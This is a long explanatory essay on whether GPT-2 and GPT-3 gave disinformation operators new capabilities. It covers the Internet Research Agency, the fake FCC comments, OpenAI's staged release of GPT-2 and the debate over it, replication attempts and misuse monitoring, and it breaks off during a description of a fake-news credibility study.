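# What GPT-2 and GPT-3 Were Said to Give Bad Actors, and the Evidence for It

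## The models, and online manipulation before them

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that have learned to write text by predicting the next piece of it. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Both could write readable paragraphs of English on many subjects. OpenAI warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse and spam, so it initially held back the full model. Over the next few years, researchers tested parts of that warning and debated the rest.

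None of these abuses was new. By 2015 a Russian company was paying hundreds of people to post under false identities, and in 2017 American marketing firms sent a government agency millions of comments in the names of people who had not written them. Whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave bad actors anything new depends on what they could already do.

### How the models write

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, start from a standard way of writing the probability of a whole text:

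p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, s₁ to sₙ are its pieces in order, and each factor is the probability of one piece given all the pieces before it. The pieces, called tokens, are common words and fragments of rarer ones. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a large amount of existing text.

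To generate text, someone types an opening, called a prompt, such as "I urge the commission to". The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, perhaps 30% for "repeal", 15% for "reject", 10% for "keep" and almost zero for unrelated words. A short piece of code picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a letter. This random picking is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt gives a different letter each time.

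Two settings affect how each token is chosen. Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between token probabilities. At 0.7, a common default, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely, which makes the text more predictable and duller. Top-k truncation, which OpenAI used for the GPT-2 samples it published, limits the choice to the k most likely tokens.

OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and did worse on technical ones. Its failures included repetition, sudden changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. OpenAI's staff chose the published samples by hand, though they thought them fairly representative. Such curation matters a good deal for any estimate of misuse, because if half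 the drafts are bad, somebody has to read them all to find the good ones.

A user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen texts so that it writes like them. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write a review for a given star rating and product category. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, which are its learned parameters, or the cooperation of whoever has them.

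GPT-2 came in four sizes. OpenAI first gave their parameter counts as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million, but acknowledged on the page for its published code, *gpt-2*, that these were wrong. The corrected counts, most of them in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* of August 2019, are 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million, so the small model that some studies call 117M is the one that others call 124M. For training text, Radford and colleagues scraped web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. They kept only links with at least three "karma", the site's approval points, as a simple way to check that someone had found the page worth reading.

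*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters in the largest version | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Versions trained | four | eight, the smallest with 125 million parameters |
| Training text | about 8 million web pages, 40 GB | 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus a larger set of Reddit-linked pages, two book collections and English Wikipedia |
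| Longest text the model can take into account | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

The new way of giving GPT-3 a task mattered more to a would-be abuser than the model's size. Fine-tuning for an ordinary language task takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put between 10 and 100 examples in GPT-3's prompt and had the model continue the pattern, without changing its parameters. GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned system on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, by 71.2% to 68.0%, but lost on Natural Questions, which calls for finer factual detail, by 29.9% to 44.5%. Participants in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that the ability to learn from a prompt had come merely from a bigger model and more training text. These benchmarks did not test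 propaganda, but anyone who wants posts in the manner of a political group can use the same method by pasting in a handful of that group's posts.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let people use the model over the internet through an API, so it could cut off their access. GPT-2 was weaker but harder to police, because anyone with a copy of its weights could run and fine-tune it without OpenAI knowing.

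### The troll farm

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to sway what a public thinks or does. The Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded and directed, ran the best-documented one before GPT-2. The company was a troll farm, meaning that it paid people to post under false identities. Much of what outsiders know about its routine comes from leaked files and former employees. The US Senate Intelligence Committee collected the employees' accounts in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose second volume appeared in October 2019.

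In 2015 the agency had about 400 employees, working 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms. Each shift, one of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Each morning the writers received "technical tasks", each with a news item, some background and the conclusion their comments should reach. They hid the political posts among others about cakes and music. Managers watched the page views and penalised anyone who missed the quota or copied old posts.

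Before writing for Americans, staff had to study tens of thousands of comments by American internet users to learn their language and what they argued about, according to one former employee. English-language writers could earn up to 65,000 roubles a month, about $1,000, while another employee reported 45,000. By July 2016, more than 80 people worked on the American audience, according to *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, a Department of Justice press release of February 2018. The Senate committee counted 10.4 million tweets, 116,000 Instagram posts and 61,500 Facebook posts from the agency as a whole.

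A rough estimate suggests that generating the text for free would have left most of the operation's costs in place. The agency belonged to a larger operation with a budget of over 73 million roubles a month, or $1.25 million. If all 400 employees had earned the top wage reported for writers, the monthly payroll would have been 26 million roubles, a little over a third of that budget. The estimate is rough because the wages and the budget come from different years and the operation had other branches. A language model also could not have done the agency's other work, which included buying server space in the United States to hide where its staff were, running hundreds of accounts under stolen or invented identities, and sending two people to America to gather intelligence.

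### Template bots and the 22 million comments

The other old method, the template bot, needs hardly any writers. It starts from a fixed text and varies it by swapping words or phrases. Its best-known use was in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all content alike.

The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that sent 8.5 million comments in favour of repealing net neutrality, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million comments in support of net neutrality.

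Jeff Kao, a data scientist, demonstrated synonym-swapping in one batch of 1.3 million comments, about 6% of the total, in *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017), published on the technology site HackerNoon. That fits the report in ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* that one hired company used a text-generation program to make over a million comments. The great majority of the 2017 fakery involved less effort at disguise. Kao found fewer than 800,000 comments that were neither duplicates nor part of a campaign, and most of the rest were exact copies or came from letter-writing and spam campaigns, some of them possibly legitimate. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss, 2019) cites Kao's analysis but goes further than it does, describing more than 21 million of the comments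 as recognisably the product of search-and-replace.

Weiss takes a worked example from that batch. One sentence has eight slots, and each slot has three interchangeable phrases. The first slot, for instance, offers "I strongly", "I want to" and "I'd like to". The choices multiply, so the sentence has

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁸ = 6,561

versions. Put two such sentences in a row and there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, which is nearly twice the number of comments the FCC received. A bot can easily make almost every comment unique, and a check for exact duplicates will then turn up next to nothing.

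The variety is shallow, however. All 6,561 versions come from 24 phrases in a fixed order, and two versions picked at random have only a (2/3)⁸ chance, about 4%, of sharing no phrase. To exploit this, Kao first converted each comment into a list of numbers that represented the average meaning of its words. Synonyms have similar numbers, so the rewordings of one template landed close together, and clustering software grouped them. One large group looked odd because no two comments in it had quite the same words, yet all had the same tone and argument. Kao then wrote search patterns that listed the alternatives for each slot, which can find every comment made from a template, and 1.3 million comments matched.

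A comment that matches a template is not necessarily fraudulent. The Technology Policy Institute, in *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020), pointed out that a fill-in-the-blanks comment is honest if a real person chose the words and signed with a true name. Kao's findings were public in November 2017, but the commission still voted three to two for repeal in December.

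Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) puts the cost of the 8.5 million comments from the industry's contractors at $4.2 million, or about 49 cents each. As in St. Petersburg, the text was not the main expense, since many of the comments were identical and very little of the money can have gone on writing them.

### Four ways for a tool to be new

By 2019 a manipulator could type varied text by hand or use a computer to produce stiff text much faster. In *AIs and Fake Comments*, Schneier and the political scientist Henry Farrell (2021) predicted that GPT-3 would make it possible to produce varied text at computer speed. The fake comments of 2017 were crude, with one using "FCC" where the next used "Federal Communications Commission". Schneier and Farrell expected enormous numbers of future fakes, each with its own wording, style and examples.

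That is a claim about added capability, meaning what an attacker can do with the model beyond what people and older tools already allowed. Showing that GPT-2 can write a racist post or a fake news story is hardly evidence of added capability, because the Internet Research Agency had 400 people who could do the same.

"New" can also mean several things, and evidence that a tool is new in one sense doesn't show that it is new in another. In the strictest sense, a tool is new if it does something that was impossible before. This is hard to show for a program that writes, because a person can write any text that a model can. The plausible candidates for something new in this sense combine volume and speed, such as writing a different, fitting reply to each of a million strangers within an hour.

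A weaker and more common claim is that the model does an old job more cheaply. OpenAI's 2019 warning about technologies "reducing the cost of generating fake content" was largely of this kind. Testing the claim requires comparing the cost of a usable text from the model, including the time someone spends reading drafts and discarding bad ones, with the cost of the same text from a hired writer. The model's speed is not enough to establish the claim, because a template bot is even faster.

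Language models could also reduce the skill that manipulation requires. The Russian agency trained its staff in American idiom and paid more for good English. A model trained on millions of English web pages can produce that idiom for anyone who can type a prompt. If this lowers the skill needed, people who could not otherwise do the work should do better with the model than without it. An expert's success with GPT-3 is weak evidence of this, since the expert may be supplying what a novice lacks.

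Finally, a model may make the operation harder to trace. It generates text token by token rather than from a list of 24 phrases, so Kao's second move would not work. The first might still work, because a thousand comments that argue for the same thing may resemble each other in meaning even if their wording differs. Investigators can also examine email addresses, timing and the accounts themselves, which better text does not make more convincing.

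The value of each of these depends on who uses it. Cheaper text saves a modest amount for a state that already employs many writers, but it could let one person with no staff run an influence operation instead of just a blog.

### From text to harm

For text to do harm, somebody has to write it and post it, and other people have to see it, believe it and act on it. The Russian operation is unusual in that there is some evidence for nearly every step.

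The output figures show how much the agency wrote. The Justice Department described how it posted the material, using false identities and rented American servers. "Blacktivist", one of the agency's Facebook pages, drew 11.2 million engagements, such as likes, shares and comments. Some Americans acted on the material, unaware of whom they were dealing with, by signing petitions, teaching self-defence classes and attending rallies. After the election, the agency organised one rally in New York for the president-elect and another against him on the same day.

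The evidence is weakest on whether the agency's posts changed what people believed. A like does not show that a post changed someone's mind, and people may share a post because they already agreed with it. The Oxford Computational Propaganda Research Project said the agency aimed to "misinform and polarize US voters". Polarisation, in which political groups move apart in their views or come to dislike each other more, affects a whole society and cannot be measured by counting shares. The indictment did not allege that the scheme had altered the result of the 2016 election.

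The steps come one after another, which limits how much a better writing tool can help. Ten times as much text produces ten times the effect only if a shortage of text was holding the operation back. Extra posts have little effect if platforms remove the accounts or nobody follows them. The wage bill in St. Petersburg and the 49-cent comments both suggest that a shortage of text often wasn't what limited operations, though it may well have limited small groups without money or English.

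Every test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 covers only some of these steps. Researchers who ask survey respondents whether a machine-written article is credible skip the posting and guarantee that someone reads it. They learn how believable respondents find the article, but people can find an article believable without changing their opinions. Someone who sends machine-written comments to a government website learns whether they get through, but not whether they would have led an official to change a policy. An expert who gets a model to produce extremist text tests only the writing. A real campaign includes every step, but nobody has an identical campaign without the model to compare it with.

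## The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released the four versions of GPT-2 one at a time between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse between releases. Its decision to hold back the larger versions started the public argument over what language models would give bad actors. It also limited who could study that question in 2019, and which versions they could use.

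### The announcement and the headlines

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2, the technical paper and some code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training text and the training code. It named four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

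People were already doing all four of the malicious things OpenAI listed. OpenAI's only general claim about what would change was that fake content and disinformation campaigns were getting cheaper. It gave no prices and did not compare the model with hired writers or template bots. It also admitted that getting a good sample took "a few tries".

If a share p of GPT-2's drafts is usable, an operator has to read 1/p drafts on average to find one. At the 50% that OpenAI estimated for familiar subjects, that is two drafts. At 10% it is ten, and reading ten short comments could easily take longer than writing one. Spammers can send out bad drafts unread, but someone who wants to pass for an American voter can't. OpenAI did not report the usable share for any of the four misuses.

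OpenAI's announcement was fairly cautious. The company said it was withholding the model because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", but called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but thought withholding it would limit how many organisations could publish such a system at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

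The phrase "too dangerous" came from the press. The research newsletter *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* cited the headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public" as fear-mongering. The Next Web blamed both OpenAI and the press. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, in an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI systems in general, and the headlines merged the two. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had got early access to the results while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. OpenAI's representatives later said they had been unsure whether the model was dangerous and were more worried about text generators as a class.

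Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, conceded that the company should have separated what GPT-2 could do from the risks of the wider class of systems, according to an article from The Verge reposted in The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). The distinction matters for judging the warning in hindsight, because a lack of harm from GPT-2 would count against a warning about GPT-2 but would be very little evidence about later models.

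### Four versions in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a plan to publish the whole family of models in stages.

| 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model while the field discussed the larger ones |
| May | 355 million | Much less risk than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
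| August | 774 million | Useful applications had appeared, and monitoring had found no malicious use |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, no strong evidence of misuse, and a help to people building detectors |

In May OpenAI also listed the factors it had weighed: how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human work that took, when others might replicate the model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It said it was uncertain about several of these. Along with the 355-million-parameter version, it published about 250,000 samples from each of the four models at each sampling setting. Outsiders could therefore study what the largest model wrote, though they could not prompt or fine-tune it.

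By August, according to OpenAI, Hugging Face had adopted a release approach similar to OpenAI's, as had the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which together had built Grover, a model for generating fake news. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the full-size GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a model of that size.

OpenAI's use of its evidence was less consistent. In its August announcement releasing the 774-million-parameter version, it reported that readers in a Cornell study had judged GPT-2's news stories credible almost as often as real ones, and wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the full model's text was only marginally more credible than that version's, and treated this as a reason to release the full model.

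Each comparison was with the previous version. A developer that works this way can go from a harmless model to a harmful one through steps that each look small. Staging is supposed to prevent this by letting the developer stop when something goes wrong, but it works only if the developer notices the problem.

By November other groups had published language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, partly to give later developers an example of a completed staged release.

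### Photoshop, astroturf and the price of a copy

Many researchers objected to the secrecy from the start. Looking back on 2019, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that many machine-learning researchers saw it as an attempt to create hype and a blow to academic openness. CSET said people in AI policy were largely pleased that somebody had started work on publication norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

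In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a detailed case for publishing the model. Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, like nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, like Photoshop. Knowing that people edit photographs protects against fake ones, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout. Zhang thought this awareness was why thirty years of Photoshop had left society largely unharmed, while Stalin could erase enemies from pictures because the public still trusted cameras. Zhang therefore argued that OpenAI should make GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible, which meant letting people use it, since people learn most about a tool that way. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

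Zhang also doubted that the model was good enough to abuse. Even OpenAI's hand-picked showpiece, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, gave the animals a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. This argument became weaker when Alec Radford, the technical paper's lead author, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang conceded in a correction that the raw samples were much closer to the hand-picked ones.

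Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (Zelikman, 2019) argued that the comparison with Photoshop failed because people mostly use pictures to support what they tell each other in words. Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Like Schneier and Farrell on GPT-3 two years later, Zelikman expected the model to combine the variety of human writing with the speed of a bot, and thought its lapses in logic would hardly show in a text as short as a comment.

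Zelikman considered how people might adapt. Websites could verify every user's identity, readers could trust only people they knew, or everyone could write at greater length, but each would take away something people value about the internet.

Zelikman had the stronger argument on astroturfing. Knowing that text may be fake helps a reader judge one suspicious article, but it doesn't help much with a thousand comments, because the reader still can't tell which are fake and may end up ignoring the real ones. However, Zelikman offered no test of whether GPT-2 could astroturf in practice, and conceded that the governments and large companies with the most to gain could build their own model. Zelikman expected a copy to be online within months, so withholding GPT-2 would mainly give lawmakers some time.

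How much time depended on the price of a copy. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated it the day after the announcement. As Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reasoned, the first GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so it would need about 80 processors for a month. Amazon rented out servers with eight processors for $7.34 an hour:

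10 servers × $7.34 × 24 hours × 30 days ≈ $53,000

Howard doubled this to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could do it on one machine for about $20,000.

Withholding the model would stop small organisations that could not spend $100,000 to reproduce it, but would hardly hinder a government. The operation to which the Internet Research Agency belonged spent $1.25 million a month, so $100,000 was less than three days' budget. Howard thought that a foreign power was the most likely serious abuser, and that the public would need the same tools to spot and answer its campaigns. Howard also valued the delay, because he thought a sudden release would have left everyone unprepared. Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard answered, "Frankly, I don't know."

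In an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog, Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, objected that OpenAI had not spent enough time showing that the model was dangerous. People who make fake news mostly copy and paste from other stories, so the quality of the writing rarely holds them back. Spam filters also check signals other than the text, such as the sender's internet address and recent activity. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, agreed that automated misinformation was a real threat but did not think that restricting this one model would solve it.

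Rao was right about the evidence. OpenAI's announcement included a list of misuses and a product-review generator, but it reported no experiment in which anyone tried to deceive a reader or get past a filter. Such experiments require access to the model, and someone has to decide who gets it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, asked at the time, in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web, how anyone could assess a risk that needed empirical testing, and who should do it. OpenAI eventually chose the testers itself.

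### Two attempts at a copy

In June a student, Connor Leahy, announced a copy of the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a technical account of the project, Leahy reported training it for about a week on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. Google had provided the computing free under a programme for researchers, and the other cloud costs were 600 to 800 euros. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

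A week later, on 13 June, Leahy decided against it. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion of the episode on the forum LessWrong, quotes Leahy's explanation at length. An hour's conversation with Clark, Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI was friendly but did not settle the matter. A talk with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, settled it. Leahy came to think that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. Leahy still stood by most of the original case for release, so the decision is not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous.

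The copy also turned out to be bad. In *Addendum*, a short follow-up, Leahy compared the two models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text x of n words to which the model gives probability p(x), the perplexity is

p(x)^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 20 means the model predicts the text about as well as a uniform random choice among 20 words would.

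| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of long passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy suspected that the copy wrote worse than even the smallest published GPT-2, though someone else might still have used it to build a better one more quickly. Some commenters on LessWrong concluded that withholding the copy had been a symbolic gesture. The failure suggests that money and hardware were not enough to reproduce GPT-2. Leahy had at least as much computing power as OpenAI and code that followed the paper closely, but small differences in the training set-up still ruined the result.

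Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen replicated GPT-2 in August. They were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, and they wanted to show how easily others could do the same. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted the published code for Grover, rebuilt the training text from Reddit links and trained a model with the full 1.5 billion parameters. The model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most of their tests. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000, which Google covered, and they published the weights. In 2023, Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* reported that people were still downloading their reconstruction of the training text nearly 500,000 times a month.

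Howard's estimates were quite accurate. The bill matched his estimate for a single training run, and a working copy took six months, where he had expected at least two. The students' success despite their inexperience makes the task look easier than it was in February, though. Each group that published something made the task easier for the next, and by August the students could start from Grover's code and settings.

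From late August, anyone could download a model much like the full GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that OpenAI's secrecy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

### What OpenAI's monitoring could find

Between releases, OpenAI looked for people misusing the versions already in circulation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019), the company's report on the staged release, sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, who might act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was people who could program well enough to build, say, a tool for web spam. The top tier was "advanced persistent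 threats", a computer security term for skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for states.

The monitoring covered public forums, where people in the lower two tiers sometimes plan abuse and disinformation. OpenAI's staff found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. They could see little of what states were doing, because state operatives do not discuss their plans on such forums. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat.

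How much this shows depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse if there was any. Suppose that the chance of some group misusing the model was m before anyone looked, and that the monitoring would have caught it with probability d. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

m(1 − d) / (1 − md)

Assume a 20% probability of misuse before anyone looks for it, and an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists, which might be about right for amateurs who boast on forums. Finding no misuse then lowers the probability to under 5%. If the chance of detection is only 5%, which is perhaps generous for a foreign intelligence service, the probability falls only to about 19%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same finding can be fairly reassuring about amateurs and almost uninformative about states.

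Even for amateurs, reading forums reveals only what people say they will do. It would not have revealed someone who generated a hundred product reviews with GPT-2 and never mentioned it. OpenAI also had a detector of machine-written text, but did not consider it accurate enough to rely on alone.

OpenAI was also deciding whether to release larger models after watching for misuse of smaller ones. In May the public had only the 124 million version, so the lack of misuse until then was evidence about a model less than a tenth the size of the full one. By November the 774 million version had been out for less than three months. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. If so, little misuse of the weaker versions was to be expected, and finding none was poor evidence about the full model.

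### Early access and the questions it answered

OpenAI gave a few outside groups early access to the larger models. Amanda Askell and Brundage said in a February discussion that the company was considering access for vetted researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. They said OpenAI was cautious because it was not confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones. By August OpenAI had four research partners and a standard legal agreement for sharing models.

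Of the partners, Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions of it.

This research was better evidence than the February list of worries, and it included a finding that weighed against the release OpenAI wanted. The Middlebury group found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. But none of the four groups was assigned to find out what a usable text cost, whether reading it changed anyone's views, or whether a campaign with GPT-2 would do better than one without it. OpenAI still had no cost figure in November, although its main claim in February had been about cost.

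The selection of partners mattered because outsiders could not check work done on the full model. Until the Brown students published their own version, researchers without an agreement had only the smaller models and OpenAI's collection of samples. The law and security publication Lawfare saw an advantage in the partnerships because they made secrecy less favourable to large institutions. It also observed that OpenAI had focused mainly on deliberate misuse and bias in the model, and urged later developers to consider a wider range of risks. OpenAI had framed the problem as outsiders getting hold of a tool, and most of the early research did the same.

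In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to release the full model, but it did not specify how bad the findings would have to be. Two months later, it had evidence that people found the text credible, that extremists could adapt the model and that detection was hard. It released the full model anyway, citing the lack of observed misuse as one reason. Because OpenAI had set no threshold, it is hard to say what evidence would have changed its decision.

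### Rules from computer security

OpenAI called its February decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maker first and the public only after the maker has had time to fix it. The previous summer, Clark had argued for selective openness in AI research, and several experts had suggested responsible disclosure as a model, according to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018).

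Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from security research, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Gokaslan complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that language models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he wrote that they did carry dangers, and that people therefore needed access to them to build defences.

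Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lesson carries over. Publishing helps attackers only if they could not have got the knowledge otherwise and are able to use it, and it helps defenders only if a defence exists and is practical to spread. Publishing software flaws therefore tends to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers can often find a flaw for themselves, while the maker can usually write a patch that removes it within weeks and send the patch to every user automatically.

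Attackers who post machine-written text exploit people's assumption that a fluent comment comes from a person with an opinion. This assumption can't be patched like software. It is useful on the whole, and warning people against it may make them distrust genuine comments too. Detectors are a partial defence, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can discard every draft it catches and post the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science.

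They also worked out that a publication most helps actors of middling ability, because very weak actors can't use it and very strong ones don't need it. Publishing a model's weights matters most to people who could run the model but couldn't afford to train it. For GPT-2 that would mean a small political group or a spam business, rather than the Russian state. This fits Howard's estimate of the cost but supports the opposite conclusion about release, because the small organisations he wanted to equip for defence have the same budgets as small attackers.

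One of Shevlane and Dafoe's recommendations conflicts with OpenAI's practice. In May, the company had treated the prospect of others publishing similar models as a factor in its decision. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that it matters whether attackers could build the model themselves, but they think a researcher should disregard the chance that another researcher will publish first, because if all researchers reasoned from that chance, they would all publish. They recommend that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

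All of this is theoretical, with GPT-2 as an illustration, and it assumes that the model is useful to attackers. If Rao was right that a lack of good prose rarely limits fake news, releasing GPT-2 would have done little to help or harm security.

### From staged release to GPT-3's API

Opinion on the experiment remained divided. In August, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry group to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that it had been useful. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little for GPT-2, which was too easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Clark said the purpose was to set a precedent, because the field would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had none.

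OpenAI did not use a staged release for GPT-3. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and treats staged release and the GPT-3 API as successive attempts to control access to AI research. A staged release can only delay access. OpenAI could pause before publishing the next version of GPT-2, but it could not take back a version it had already published. With the API, it could remove users and change its rules as it learned what they were doing.

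That control lasts only as long as others cannot build an equivalent. Shevlane discusses the "compute moat", the cost of the computing power needed to train a rival model. For GPT-2 that cost was about $50,000, and two students trained an equivalent with Google's help. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

The API also put OpenAI in a much better position to find misuse than reading forums had, because abusers of GPT-3 had to send their prompts to the company. Outsiders still depended on what OpenAI chose to tell them, and Shevlane considers the study of how people were using GPT-3 a missed opportunity for academic research.

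Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, a group that trained and published large language models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that delaying publication was no solution. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. This is a stronger form of Howard's worry about foreign powers. The argument leaves out the people in the middle of Shevlane and Dafoe's scale, who each do less damage but are the ones a release helps.

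In 2024, after moving to the AI company Anthropic, Clark compared the decision to a trade in the financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison (2024) quoted the passage in *GPT-2 five years later* and added that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

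## Fake news stories: could readers tell?

In February 2019, OpenAI put misleading news first on its list of possible misuses. Within months, researchers were showing readers machine-written stories. Some researchers asked whether a story was credible, and others asked whether a person or a machine had written it. The answers can differ because a reader can believe a journalist wrote a story and still think it is false.

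### The seized ship

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, a privacy advocate, published an early test in the magazine Foreign Affairs in 2019. In *Not Your Father's Bots*, which Al Majalla reposted, they claimed that a machine could now write convincing news about complex foreign policy, which made large-scale machine-written disinformation possible. The article compares GPT-2 only with human trolls, despite its title, and not with older bots, which could vary a template but could not write up a new event. It ends by warning that foreign governments might soon influence readers cheaply, with "no St. Petersburg troll farm needed".

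Kreps and McCain imagined a campaign in which a person writes the opening of a false story, including the lie itself, and GPT-2 writes the rest. GPT-2 could not easily be made to argue for a particular view, but that hardly matters in such a campaign, because its text only has to sound right, with plausible details and quotations.

To test this, the researchers gave the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, then the largest public version, the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They chose the three most convincing of 20 continuations. They recruited about 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read the real opening, followed by either the rest of the real article or one of the three continuations, so each version had about 125 readers.

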